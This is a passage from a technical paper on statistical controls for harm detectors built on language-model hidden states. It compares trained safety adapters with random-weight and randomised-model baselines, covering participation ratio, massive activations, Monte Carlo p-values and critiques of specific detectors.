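That substitution is rough, because the participation ratio does not depend on the direction of δ. When the spread is unequal, the typical separation is about |δ|/√(tr Σ), which is the distance between the class means divided by the square root of the total within-class variance. Anyone with saved hidden states can compute it directly. If δ lies along a principal direction that accounts for a share s of the within-class variance, the typical separation is D√s, and 1/s replaces k.

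If one direction carries 30 per cent of the variance and 700 others carry 0.1 per cent each, the participation ratio is 11. The k that matters is 3.3 if harmful and harmless texts differ along the large direction, but 1,000 if they differ along one of the small ones. In the second case, random directions are almost useless, although the participation ratio is the same.

Other ways of counting can give very different answers. Effective rank, which is based on entropy, is 181 for this same spectrum. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the two measures can disagree when the spectrum has a heavy tail, because entropy gives more weight to the many small directions. The participation ratio also depends on the choice of texts. It cannot exceed the number of texts minus one, and for a mixture of harmful and harmless texts it reflects the gap between the classes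 as well as the scatter within them. In the example with k = 10 and D = 3, an even mixture has a participation ratio of 7.7.

### When a few coordinates are huge

Some language models have massive activations, which are values in one or two coordinates of the hidden state that are far larger than all the others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas the largest values in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model were 30 to 40. At the depths where massive activations appeared, one or two principal directions accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance, while in models without them it took hundreds of directions.

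Reblitz-Richardson found that one coordinate accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and another for 32 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In one set of measurements, the participation ratio was 1.0 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama, and standardising the coordinates raised it to 39 and 89. In the table above, the same models have ratios of 27 to 97 at content tokens, so the ratio depends heavily on which tokens and texts go into the covariance.

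The score w·h is a sum over coordinates. If one coordinate varies far more than the rest, it determines the ranking for nearly every random w, so two seeds put the texts in either the same order or the reverse order. The squared correlation between the scores from two random directions averages about 1/PR, where PR is the participation ratio. The typical correlation is 0.16 in size at a PR of 40 and 0.32 at a PR of 10. At a PR of 1, the scores agree perfectly apart from the sign. If fifty random adapters all detect a signal, they may therefore all be measuring the same coordinate.

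This helps detection only if the harmful and harmless texts differ along the coordinate. Suppose the coordinate carries 59 per cent of the within-class variance. If the texts differ along it, the relevant k is only 1.7, and random directions do nearly as well as the coordinate itself. If they do not, the coordinate adds noise to every random score and cuts the typical separation to 64 per cent of what it would otherwise be.

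A huge coordinate that has the same value in every text does no harm to a linear score, because it shifts all the scores equally, but it distorts cosines. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) shows in a lemma that as the coordinate two vectors share grows, their cosine approaches 1, whatever the other coordinates contain. In Gemma models, such coordinates inflated the similarity between directions that represent negation in different languages, and *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) sets them to zero before comparing directions. Tsatsos found that the raw cosine between two models' safety directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 in one model family, depending on which prompts were left out.

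Averaging over tokens can turn even a constant hidden state into a signal of text length. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, once a token develops massive activations, its hidden state stays almost the same in later layers, whatever the input. If the first token has this constant state c, as it often does, the average over a text of L tokens contains c/L. A coordinate of 8,000 in c then adds 160 to the average for a 50-token text but 80 for a 100-token text. If ordinary coordinates are of order 1, almost every random direction will rank the texts by length, with the random seed determining whether longer texts score higher or lower.

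*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that the first token dominated the average when comparing the hidden states of word pairs in Qwen2 and Phi-3. With all tokens included, the cosine was close to 1.000 for essentially any pair, including random ones. The paper addressed this by dropping the first token. Doing so and standardising each coordinate removes most of the problem for random detectors too, although large coordinates can also spoil the random baselines that a trained detector has to beat.

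### A random layer under a trained readout

Many "untrained" adapters have a trained readout, and the expected score is then much higher. As shown earlier, a trained linear readout on Rh, where R is a random matrix, is a linear probe on h that can use only the directions R keeps. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma limits how much R distorts the geometry. In the version that *DIDS* (2025), a paper on selecting training data, uses, any m points fit into n dimensions with

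(1 − ε)|u − v|² ≤ |Ru − Rv|² ≤ (1 + ε)|u − v|² for every pair u, v,

as long as n > 8 ln(m)/ε². A suitably scaled random matrix will do, with high probability if n is somewhat larger than this minimum.

For 1,000 texts and a tolerance of 20 per cent, the formula requires 1,382 dimensions. This figure does not depend on the original dimension, so it would be the same for hidden states with a million coordinates. For a tolerance of 10 per cent, the formula requires 5,526 dimensions, more than the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states. But the lemma covers the worst of about 500,000 pairs, and most pairs have much smaller errors. The typical error in a squared distance is √(2/n), where n is the number of dimensions after projection. This is 18 per cent for 64 dimensions and below 4 per cent for 1,382.

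Nearly preserving distances does not guarantee that the classes stay separable. *Is margin preserved after random projection?* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2012) gives a counterexample with four points, two at height 1 and two at height −1, which a horizontal line separates. If the points lie 1 unit to the left and right of the centre, projecting them onto a random line keeps the classes apart half of the time. If they lie 10 units to each side, it does so only 6 per cent of the time, although the vertical gap is the same. A massive activation unrelated to harm stretches the hidden states in the same way.

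Shi and colleagues also prove a positive result for a normalised margin γ, which divides each point's distance from the boundary by the length of its vector. (The boundary passes through the origin.) If m points have margin γ, then with probability at least 1 − η their random projections are separable with a margin of at least γ − 2ε/(1 − ε), provided that

n > 12 ln(6m/η) / (3ε² − 2ε³).

For 1,000 texts and 95 per cent confidence, the guarantee holds with about 1,350 dimensions at a margin of 0.5 and more than 21,000 at a margin of 0.1. The second guarantee is no use for a model with 4,096 coordinates, but it is only a sufficient condition, so a projection with far fewer dimensions may still work.

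The equal-spread model better estimates the typical loss. When n is smaller than k, the best readout on n random directions reaches a separation of about D√(n/k). Once n is at least k, it can recover all of D, given enough training texts. With D = 3 and 64 random directions, the AUC is about 0.60 if the hidden states spread over 4,096 directions, but 0.98 if they spread over 40. An AUC of 0.98 from a readout trained on a 64-dimensional random adapter may therefore reflect only the low dimension of the hidden states.

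Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used this set-up as a control in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They trained probes on the hidden states to predict attributes such as whether a person in a story had acted intentionally, then trained the same kind of probe on a 64-dimensional random projection of those states. Across five models, the probes on the full hidden states generally did better, so the projection usually lost some useful information.

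A nonlinear random layer can also let a linear readout pick up curved boundaries that a linear probe would miss. *Rethinking the shape convention of an MLP* (2025) traces the idea to random features, a 2007 method in which a fixed random layer approximates a kernel (a function that measures how similar two inputs are), and to reservoir computing, which trains only the readout of a fixed random network. A wide random adapter with a trained readout is thus an established type of classifier.

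With 1,000 training texts and at least 1,000 random nonlinear features, a linear readout can usually reproduce any set of labels exactly, even labels assigned by coin flips. A perfect score on the training texts is then no evidence that the readout detects harm, and only its score on held-out texts can provide that evidence.

### Nonlinear units, norms and attention averages

Applying a sigmoid to a random linear score doesn't change the AUC, because the texts stay in the same order. A unit that sets negative values to zero, max(0, w·h), loses some information, because all texts with negative scores become tied.

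Adding up many such units has a larger effect. If the entries of w are independent standard normal numbers, the average of max(0, w·h) over all w is |h|/√(2π). Averaging the outputs of a random layer with thousands of units therefore measures the length of the hidden state for nearly every seed. The norm of a random linear map's output does the same, as the calculation for the Phi-2 adapter showed.

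The argument for an average AUC of 0.5 fails for these detectors because reversing the sign of every weight, which would reverse a linear score, leaves the norm unchanged and the average of many units nearly unchanged. If the hidden state's length, |h|, is greater for a random harmful text than for a random harmless one 80 per cent of the time, almost every seed will give an AUC near 0.8, even if nobody chooses the score's sign. The developer should therefore compare the adapter with |h| itself rather than with chance.

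Random attention adds an average over tokens. Standard heads use separate matrices for queries and keys, and when both are random and independent, the score for any pair of tokens averages zero over the seeds. The head therefore has no built-in preference for dangerous tokens or for tokens that resemble the current one. If one random matrix produced both the queries and the keys, the head could favour similar tokens, because attention scores are inner products and the shared matrix would roughly preserve them. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) gives a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for this case, in which 12 ln(N)/(ε² − ε³) dimensions keep every inner product among N vectors of length at most 1 within ε of its original value. That is about 2,600 dimensions for 1,000 vectors and ε = 0.2, far more than an ordinary attention head has.

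A softmax head with small random weights, like the one in the Phi-2 adapter, roughly averages over the tokens, and the average can be a better input than any single token. Suppose that at each token the classes differ by 0.3 within-class standard deviations along a random direction, and that the noise in any two tokens of the same text has a correlation of 0.1. Averaging 100 tokens divides the noise by about three, so the separation rises to 0.91 and the AUC from 0.58 to 0.74. Untrained weights can produce this gain because a text tends to stay on one subject, which may be its harmfulness or simply its topic.

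### No new information about harm

A random map can lose information about harm, keep it, or make it easier for a readout to use, but it cannot create any. If nobody used the labels to set the weights, the adapter's output depends only on the hidden states and a random draw that is independent of the labels. The data-processing inequality then implies that the output carries no more information about the label than the hidden states do.

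The same inequality applies to the frozen model, which computes its hidden states from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the label than the text does. Pretraining can still make a large practical difference by arranging that information so a simple readout can find it. A random adapter inherits this arrangement, along with any surface differences between the texts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that a random-guessing baseline conflates what the model computed with structure that was already in the input.

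## Compare the trained detector with many random ones

The formulas for random directions assume bell curves and equal spread, and real hidden states have neither. A developer who has saved the hidden states can instead score the same texts with a few hundred random adapters. Their scores form a random-adapter null, the range that this architecture reaches on these texts without training. A trained adapter has to score above that range before its developer can credit the training.

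### Four arms

The full comparison has four arms, which all use the same pretrained model, the same split into training, validation and test texts, and the same rule for combining tokens into one score per text.

| Arm | Adapter | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random | Random | Random |
| Random adapter | Random | Trained |
| No adapter | None | Trained on the raw hidden states |
| Trained adapter | Trained | Trained |

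Only the gap between the trained adapter and the random adapter, both with trained readouts, isolates what training the adapter added. The gap between the trained adapter and no adapter shows whether the adapter is worth building. The two gaps can differ, because a narrow random adapter discards most of the hidden state. A trained adapter of the same width can beat it easily and still do no better than a linear probe on the raw states.

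The gap between the random adapter with a trained readout and the fully random arm shows how much the readout learns from the labels. If the readout does better on raw hidden states than on the random adapter's output, the random weights have lost useful information. The readout can also do better on the adapter's output if the random adapter is nonlinear or averages its inputs. The fully random arm shows how much signal there is without labels. Its reference AUC is 0.5 if the score is linear with a fixed sign, or the AUC of the hidden state's own norm if the score is a norm.

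Only the adapter's weights should change between random draws, because even the choice of tokens can change the detector. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that, at the same layer and for the same prompts, the harm direction from the last token lay about 73 degrees from the one obtained by taking each coordinate's maximum over the prompt's tokens. A random adapter that uses the last token would therefore differ from a trained adapter that uses the maximum even before training.

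Training usually changes the size of the weights. This makes no difference to a linear adapter whose readout can rescale its output, but it matters for attention heads and for adapters that feed back into the model. A second set of random draws, with each matrix rescaled to the norm of its trained counterpart, controls for size. An ordinary LoRA adapter starts at BA = 0, so its random-adapter and no-adapter arms are identical. Drawing both A and B at random and rescaling BA to the norm of the trained BA tests whether any disturbance of that size would help.

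Developers often train the adapter and the readout together. For this comparison, they should discard that readout and fit a new one on the finished adapter, using the same labels and search over settings as for the random adapters. They should also train more than one adapter, because scores can vary widely between seeds. In the LoRA-Guard experiments of Elesedy and colleagues, Llama2-7b adapters of rank 128 had a median score of 0.74 on ToxicChat with the smaller of two batch sizes, but the best and worst of three seeds were 0.74 apart. At rank 32 and the larger batch size, the gap was only 0.01. Comparing each trained adapter with its own random starting point removes some of this noise.

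### A p-value from random draws

With B random adapters, the p-value for a trained adapter is

p = (1 + number of random results at least as good) / (B + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this formula for testing explanations of neural networks in general. If training had changed nothing relevant, the trained adapter would be one more random draw, equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). The 1 in the formula's numerator counts the trained adapter itself, so p cannot be zero.

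The formula is valid for any B, but a small B limits what the test can detect. The last column below assumes that a random adapter matches the trained one 2 per cent of the time.

| Random adapters (B) | Smallest possible p | Random results that may match or beat the trained one at p ≤ 0.05 | Chance of reaching p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 0 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 4 | 95% |
| 200 | 0.0050 | 9 | 99% |

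Two hundred draws take little compute when they reuse saved hidden states. An adapter that feeds back into the model needs a new pass through the model for each draw, so a developer may have enough compute for only 20.

This p-value accounts for the random draw of weights but not the choice of test texts. A bootstrap gives an interval for the gap between two arms that reflects the choice of texts. It resamples the test texts with replacement a few thousand times and recomputes the gap each time.

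### Repeat the search inside the null

*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. A developer who tries several layers, both signs and a few seeds runs the same risk of a false positive.

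The remedy is to put every random adapter through the same search as the trained one. If the developer tried 32 layers and kept the one with the best validation AUC, or reversed the detector's scores when its validation AUC was below 0.5, each random adapter gets the same treatment. If the developer trained ten adapters and kept the best, each null result is the best of ten random adapters, so 200 null results require 2,000 random adapters. It is simpler to report the average over all ten trained adapters and compare it with averages over sets of ten random ones.

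The textbook alternative, multiplying the p-value by the number of layers tried, works badly here. With 32 layers and 200 random adapters, the smallest possible corrected p-value is 32/201, or about 0.16, so no adapter could pass. The correction is also too strict because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the 32 layers are not 32 separate attempts. Repeating the layer search for each random adapter accounts for this overlap automatically.

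### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a 64-unit adapter, tries it at eight layers and keeps the layer with the highest validation AUC. The developer then runs 200 random adapters through the same search. The test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts. All the numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that the scores are normally distributed.

| Arm | Test AUC | Harmful texts caught at 5% false positives |
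|---|---|---|
| Fully random, sign chosen on validation texts | 0.61 (average) | 11% |
| Random adapter, trained readout | 0.929 (average) | 67% |
| No adapter, trained readout | 0.948 | 74% |
| Trained adapter, trained readout | 0.950 | 75% |

One of the 200 random adapters with a trained readout reaches an AUC of 0.950, so p = 2/201, or about 0.01. Training the adapter raised the AUC by 0.021 over the average random adapter (bootstrap interval 0.013 to 0.029), and the detector catches 75 of every 100 harmful texts instead of 67, so the adapter has learned something. But its AUC is only 0.002 higher than that of a linear probe with no adapter (interval −0.003 to 0.007), so the probe would have worked about as well.

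Reporting only the p-value, or only the gap in standard deviations of the null, would have hidden this. If the random adapters had a standard deviation of 0.008, the trained one would be 2.6 standard deviations above their average. With a wider adapter, the random results would be closer together, so a smaller gap could look more impressive.

Choosing the best layer for each random adapter can also change the conclusion. Suppose the trained adapter scored 0.941, and 3 of the 200 random adapters matched it when tested on only one layer. That gives p = 0.02. If 14 matched it when the best of all eight layers was chosen for each, p would be 0.075, and only the second figure would be fair.

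### Random directions in HERALD

*HERALD* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference, reports a comparison of this kind. Its detector has one direction per layer and computes the cosine between that direction and the prompt's last hidden state at that layer. This gives a curve of harm scores across the layers. Seven numbers describe the curve, including its final value, its total rise and the layer where it first becomes high. A small trained network with 288 parameters turns these numbers into the detector's score.

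The directions come from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which corrects the difference between the class means for the scatter within each class. Mohammad and Bayazıt also tried the uncorrected difference of means and random directions. The figures are average F1 scores over eight benchmarks.

| Directions | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
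| Difference of means | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| LDA | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Fitting the directions therefore added a little over 9 points on each model, and the difference of means accounted for 8.6 of them. The random control still has the trained readout and information from every layer, so it corresponds to the random-adapter arm, not to an untrained detector. There is no fully random arm, so these figures don't measure how much the random directions would separate without labels.

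Whether 77 is most of the way to 86 depends on the score expected by chance. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts flagged). The slides list macro-F1 as their metric, which averages the F1 scores of the harmful and harmless classes. Flagging texts by coin flip gives a macro-F1 of 50 if half the texts are harmful and about 40 if one in ten is. With ordinary F1, flagging everything gives 67 if half the texts are harmful and 95 if nine in ten are. The slides do not give the class balance.

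Two other results from the slides make 77 look less remarkable. A version with fitted directions that used only the first token scored 80.6 on Llama. In these models, a token's hidden state cannot depend on later tokens, so this version had no information about the rest of the prompt. Either first words are informative on these benchmarks or a high F1 is easy to get. When Mohammad and Bayazıt left out a step that stabilises LDA, the fitted directions fell to 63.7 on OLMo, 16 points below the random ones. Fitted directions can match noise in the training texts so closely that they perform worse than random ones.

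All the results are averages over three seeds. Even if each seed drew new random directions, three draws cannot give a Monte Carlo p-value below 0.25. A 9-point gap on three different models is probably still real, but a few hundred draws would have settled whether it is and shown how much random directions vary.

### What trained safety adapters report

Random-weight controls are not standard for trained safety adapters. The main guardrail comparison by Krishna and colleagues at Apple includes no adapter with random weights. Its no-adapter baseline is a logistic regression on the raw hidden states, which scored 0.90 on both unsafe prompts and unsafe responses. The best trained adapter scored 0.93 on both. A simpler adapter, a stack of bottleneck layers beside the model, scored 0.92 on prompts and 0.91 on responses, and it matched the logistic regression's 0.83 on hallucinated summaries.

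A random control would be most useful for the best of these adapters, the one that had already learned to imitate the language model. Two controls with trained readouts would be needed to separate the effects of safety training, imitation and simply reading every layer. One would use the adapter after it had learned to imitate the model but before safety training, and the other would use a copy with random weights.

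Elesedy and colleagues partly made this comparison, perhaps without intending to. An ordinary LoRA adapter does nothing before training, so their linear head without LoRA is also the control with an untrained adapter and a trained readout. They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on the same features, which tests whether a more flexible readout could replace the adapter. Their baselines do not include a random LoRA adapter that changes the hidden states.

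### Cheap methods between random and trained

Several detectors need more than random weights but far less than a trained adapter. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, describes one called LatentBiopsy, which uses no harmful examples to fit its parameters. It takes the last-token hidden states of 200 safe prompts and finds their first principal component c, the direction along which they vary most. For a new prompt with hidden state h, it computes the angle

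θ = arccos(h·c / |h|)

and scores the prompt by how far θ lies from the average angle of the safe prompts, in either direction. On six small Qwen models, harmful prompts stood out from ordinary ones with AUCs between 0.937 and 0.964.

That is far better than a random direction should do, but the paper has no random reference directions for comparison. Llorente-Saguer also used labels to choose the layer, based on its AUC on the harmful test prompts. This probably matters little, since the AUC varied by less than 0.08 between layers. It is more worrying that the harmful prompts had almost identical angles, with a spread five to nine times smaller than the safe prompts had. Llorente-Saguer suspected that the harmful prompts, all from a collection called AdvBench, shared a template.

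The later work on harmful intent found that every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop, while almost none of the safe prompts do. A classifier that checks only the final punctuation mark has an AUC above 0.99. LatentBiopsy reads the hidden state of the last token, and its description includes no step that removes punctuation, so the detector may mostly have been detecting full stops.

In the later experiments, Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation, took each coordinate's maximum over all tokens and added harmful prompts from two other collections. The table compares methods under these conditions on 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The averages for the random direction and the angle come from the results for each model.

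| Method | Fitted on | Average AUC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from the average safe prompt | 100 safe prompts | 0.61 | under 1% |
| One random direction | Nothing | 0.64 | 3% |
| First principal component | 100 safe prompts | 0.665 | 1% |
| Difference of means | 100 prompts per class | 0.975 | 71% |
| Optimised direction | 100 prompts per class | 0.982 | 80% |

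The angle did worse than the random direction on 7 of the 12 models. An angle from the average safe prompt had scored about 0.93 in the original LatentBiopsy experiments, but it now averaged 0.68 on the same two model families. Punctuation, the choice of tokens and the new prompts could each explain the drop. Someone who compared the 0.68 only with chance might still have called the angle a weak zero-shot harm detector.

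A hundred labelled examples per class make a much larger difference. The optimised direction starts from the difference of means and maximises a smooth version of the AUC, the average of σ(w·(xᵢ − xⱼ)) over all pairs of a harmful prompt xᵢ and a harmless prompt xⱼ. This second step raised the AUC by 0.007, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1 per cent false-positive rate rose by nine percentage points. A comparison of the four arms should therefore report the share caught at a low false-positive rate as well as the AUC.

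The random directions did about as well as the earlier theory allows. An AUC of 0.975 corresponds to a separation of about 2.8 along the best direction. Under the equal-spread model, random directions average an AUC of 0.64 if the hidden states spread over roughly 20 directions, although these models have between 896 and 2,048 coordinates. Text length may also have helped, because a longer prompt tends to have higher maxima in every coordinate.

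But these random directions have two weaknesses as controls. Llorente-Saguer drew only one per model, always with seed 42, and chose its sign on the test prompts. The scores range from 0.54 to 0.74. On Gemma-3, the random direction scored 0.74 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.57 for the base version. With one draw per model, we can't tell whether the two models differ or one draw was lucky.

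### Truth probes trained without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, raises the same problem for truth instead of harm. It turns each question into two texts, one that answers yes and one that answers no, and trains a probe without telling it which answer is right. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two texts, training minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

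The first term makes the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second pushes the probe away from outputting 0.5 for every input.

High accuracy from such a probe doesn't by itself show that the training objective found truth, because much of that accuracy can come from how the data is prepared before training. The two texts in a pair share a topic and nearly all their wording, so comparing them cancels most of the variation unrelated to the answer. CCS also subtracts the average hidden state of all the yes texts and of all the no texts, which removes the trace of the answer word. Both steps increase truth's share of the remaining variance, and a random direction's separation grows with the square root of that share. Random probes on the same centred pairs can therefore be well above chance.

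A fair null gives random probes everything CCS gets except the objective, so they use the same pairs and the same centring. The objective gives the same loss to a probe for truth and a probe for falsehood, so someone has to pick the sign with labels or a convention, and the random probes need the same rule. If CCS starts from ten random initialisations and keeps the probe with the lowest loss, each null result should be the lowest-loss probe out of ten random ones. Any accuracy above this null comes from the objective.

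### When the null itself fails

Random directions drawn uniformly may be too easy for the trained detector to beat, because most of them point mainly where hidden states hardly vary. Some researchers therefore draw w from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the hidden states. The random directions then resemble the data, including any huge coordinates.

Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a direction lies within a small subspace of moral concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. A direction counts as related to the subspace if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores for random directions. That percentile was 0.26 in OLMo-3 and 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 59 per cent of its variance in one coordinate. Nearly all the random directions in Qwen2.5-7B pointed along that coordinate, and so did many of the real ones. The 95th percentile of the cosine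 between two random directions was 0.995. A null like this is saturated, so hardly any direction can exceed it.

The same thing would happen to a null for harm scores, because matching the covariance also gives the huge coordinate the largest weight. If 1,000 other coordinates share the remaining variance equally, matching raises the huge coordinate's typical share of the score's variance from 59 to more than 99.9 per cent, so 200 random detectors are effectively copies of one. A good adapter will then look ordinary if that coordinate happens to separate the test texts, and almost any adapter will look good if it carries no information about them.

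Reblitz-Richardson corrects for this by standardising the coordinates, using texts of the same format and the same token position, and then recomputing both the real directions and the null. An alternative is to remove each coordinate that holds more than 5 per cent of the variance. On a well-behaved model, the result should be the same before and after the correction, as it was for OLMo-3. The two methods can give conflicting results. For the refusal direction, standardising gave 0.20 against 0.10 for the controls, while removing coordinates gave 0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls. Reblitz-Richardson treats such a conflict as a reason to change the token position or the prompt format and measure again.

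Standardising does not fix every null. Reblitz-Richardson ran a positive control at the last formatting token before OLMo-3's reply, using directions known to be moral. Each direction should lie largely within the subspace that the others span. They scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, which was 0.557. Standardising lowered the null only to 0.52, because the largest coordinate held just 0.2 per cent of the variance. The null was high because the hidden states at that token spread over too few directions, about 15 by the participation ratio. A three-dimensional subspace of a 15-dimensional space covers about √(3/15), or 0.45, of a random vector's length, so a real direction is hard to tell from a random one.

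The test would miss a concept at such a position even if it were present, so a low score there is not evidence that the concept is absent. The remedy is to mark the position as invalid for this test and measure elsewhere. The moral directions passed their check at the request's tokens.

A developer can build a positive control for the four arms by planting a signal in a set of only harmless texts. The developer adds a small fixed vector to the hidden states of half the texts, scaled so that the best direction reaches an AUC of about 0.8, then trains an adapter to find the altered texts and compares it with 200 random adapters. If the trained adapter doesn't beat the random ones, a similar failure on harm labels is little evidence about harm. This can easily happen with a wide adapter, because a readout trained on top of random weights detects the planted vector just as well. The developer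 then needs to repeat the comparison with a narrower adapter before crediting training with any improvement.

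## Randomise the language model beneath the detector

All four arms of that comparison use the same pretrained model, so they cannot show how much of the signal depends on what the model learned in pretraining. A trained adapter might beat every random one on Llama and still do almost as well on a copy of Llama with random weights, because it has learned to pick out dangerous words. To check this, a developer repeats the whole procedure on randomised copies of the language model, which gives a random-model null. If the pretrained model does no better than this null, the text's tokens and the architecture are enough to explain the score.

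### Why a random model still carries a signal

A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token in a table of embeddings. In a randomised model these vectors are random, but every occurrence of "bomb" still gets the same one. If eᵥ is the vector for token v, and v occurs nᵥ times in a text of L tokens, a linear probe on the average vector gives the score

w·h̄ = (1/L) Σᵥ nᵥ(w·eᵥ).

This is a word-count classifier that gives token v the weight w·eᵥ. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the vectors have coordinates, so the weights cannot all be set independently. But random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so w can still give a chosen word a large weight and the others small ones. For random embeddings of length 1 with 768 coordinates, setting w equal to the vector for "bomb" gives that word a weight of 1 and any other word a random weight of about 0.04 in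 size. The weights of 100 other words add up to noise of about 0.36. If "bomb" appeared once in every harmful text and in no harmless one, the separation would be 2.8 and the AUC 0.975, even though the language model had learned nothing.

Random layers blur this signal but don't erase it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so the word vectors stay in the sum.

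Researchers noticed the effect before large language models existed. Conneau and colleagues (2018) studied sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a vector, and found that probes recovered many linguistic properties from untrained ones. Wieting and Kiela (2019) combined pretrained word vectors with random layers and nearly matched well-known trained encoders on standard classification tasks. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that random recurrent networks did very well on grammatical tasks, but not when the probe was trained on fewer labelled examples.

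A plausible reason for that last result is that random embeddings place "rifle" no nearer to "gun" than to "soup", so the probe needs training examples of each word. Pretrained embeddings let it generalise from one word to the other. A developer should run the test with 50 or 100 labels as well as with the full training set, since pretraining may matter much more when labels are scarce.

### Choosing what to randomise

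| Variant | What it removes | What a detector can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise all weights | Everything the model learned | Which tokens occur, their order, text length |
| Randomise the blocks, keep the embeddings | What the blocks learned to compute | Learned word vectors, plus all of the above |
| Randomise one block | What that block learned | The output of earlier blocks |
| Use an early checkpoint | What the model learned later | What it had learned by then |
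| Keep the model, replace each token's embedding with fresh noise | The link between words and vectors | Text length |

Only the first variant tests whether pretraining matters at all. Keeping the embeddings makes the null harder to beat, because they also come from pretraining. A detector that fails to beat this null may still depend on pretraining, but only through the embeddings.

Full randomisation also requires choosing a scale for the weights. The developer can use the model's original starting weights, which the makers of the Pythia models published as "step 0". In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested both step 0 and new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. By several measures, the rescaled models resembled the trained ones more closely than step 0 did. Heap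 and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights at each layer controls how activations grow from block to block. If a detector beats the step-0 null but not the rescaled one, it may have gained little from pretraining beyond better-scaled weights.

Randomising one block helps locate a signal. If the score drops right after the block, the block may have contributed information, or its random output may have drowned out the information already there. Rescaling that output to its usual size helps separate these explanations. Randomising a block after the layer that the detector reads should change nothing, so it is a quick check on the code.

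Early checkpoints show when a signal appears, but they come from a single training run and are not independent draws from a null distribution. The last variant in the table, the control that Heap and colleagues used, draws a new random vector every time a token occurs, so "bomb" has a different vector at each occurrence. A harm detector that still scores above chance with this control must be using text length, unless the code has a leak.

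### Rotating the hidden states changes nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the hidden states among the cheap nulls. They are useless for an ordinary linear probe. A rotation multiplies every hidden state by an orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles, so the probe can rotate with the data:

(Qw)·(Qh) = w·h.

Training on the rotated states will produce Qw, because the usual penalty on the length of the weight vector is the same for Qw as for w. Every null result then equals the real one, and the Monte Carlo p-value is (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1, however good the detector is.

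Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, show more generally that if g is an invertible change of coordinates and f is a probe, then f∘g⁻¹ gives the transformed states the same scores that f gave the original ones. They also prove that, under mild conditions, two models with identical output scores have final hidden states that differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a shift if the output layer has biases. The coordinates are therefore partly arbitrary, and Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should not depend on them.

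Rotating the states by a random rotation Q does not help with random adapters either. If the entries of the adapter matrix R are drawn independently from the same zero-mean normal distribution, RQ has the same distribution as R. If the probe w is not retrained, rotating the states gives the score w·(Qh) = (Qᵀw)·h. This is the score along a random direction in the original states, which the developer already has as a null.

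Rotation is a valid test of claims about individual coordinates, such as the claim that one neuron detects harm. It also affects probes restricted to a few products of coordinates. In Lee and Kondor's experiments, these sparse probes failed after a change of coordinates, while full quadratic probes matched their original scores to machine precision.

Coordinate scaling complicates the argument. Tsatsos divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have 1. Standardising shrinks the large coordinate to the size of the others. A rotation before standardising spreads it over all the new coordinates, whose variances then average about 3.4, so dividing by their standard deviations no longer equalises the original directions. The penalty for using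 the large direction falls by a factor of over a thousand, while the penalty for using the others rises by a factor of about 3.4. The fitted probe and its AUC can therefore change, although the hidden states contain the same information.

Without a penalty, and with enough training texts to determine the weights, the scores would stay the same even after standardising. Tsatsos had 450 prompts and between 3,584 and 5,120 coordinates, so many weight vectors fit the training texts equally well, and the penalty determines which one is used. Rotating after standardising makes the scores exactly equal again, which makes the null useless.

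### Dead salmons in BERT and Pythia

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and asked it to judge the emotions of people in photographs. *The Dead Salmons* borrows the name for any case in which a full analysis still produces an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its opening example uses BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, with random weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and several principal components of its hidden states correlated with whether a review was positive (p < 0.05, uncorrected). Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations. It would not help when a result is far above chance but no higher than the result from a random network, which the paper treats as the harder problem.

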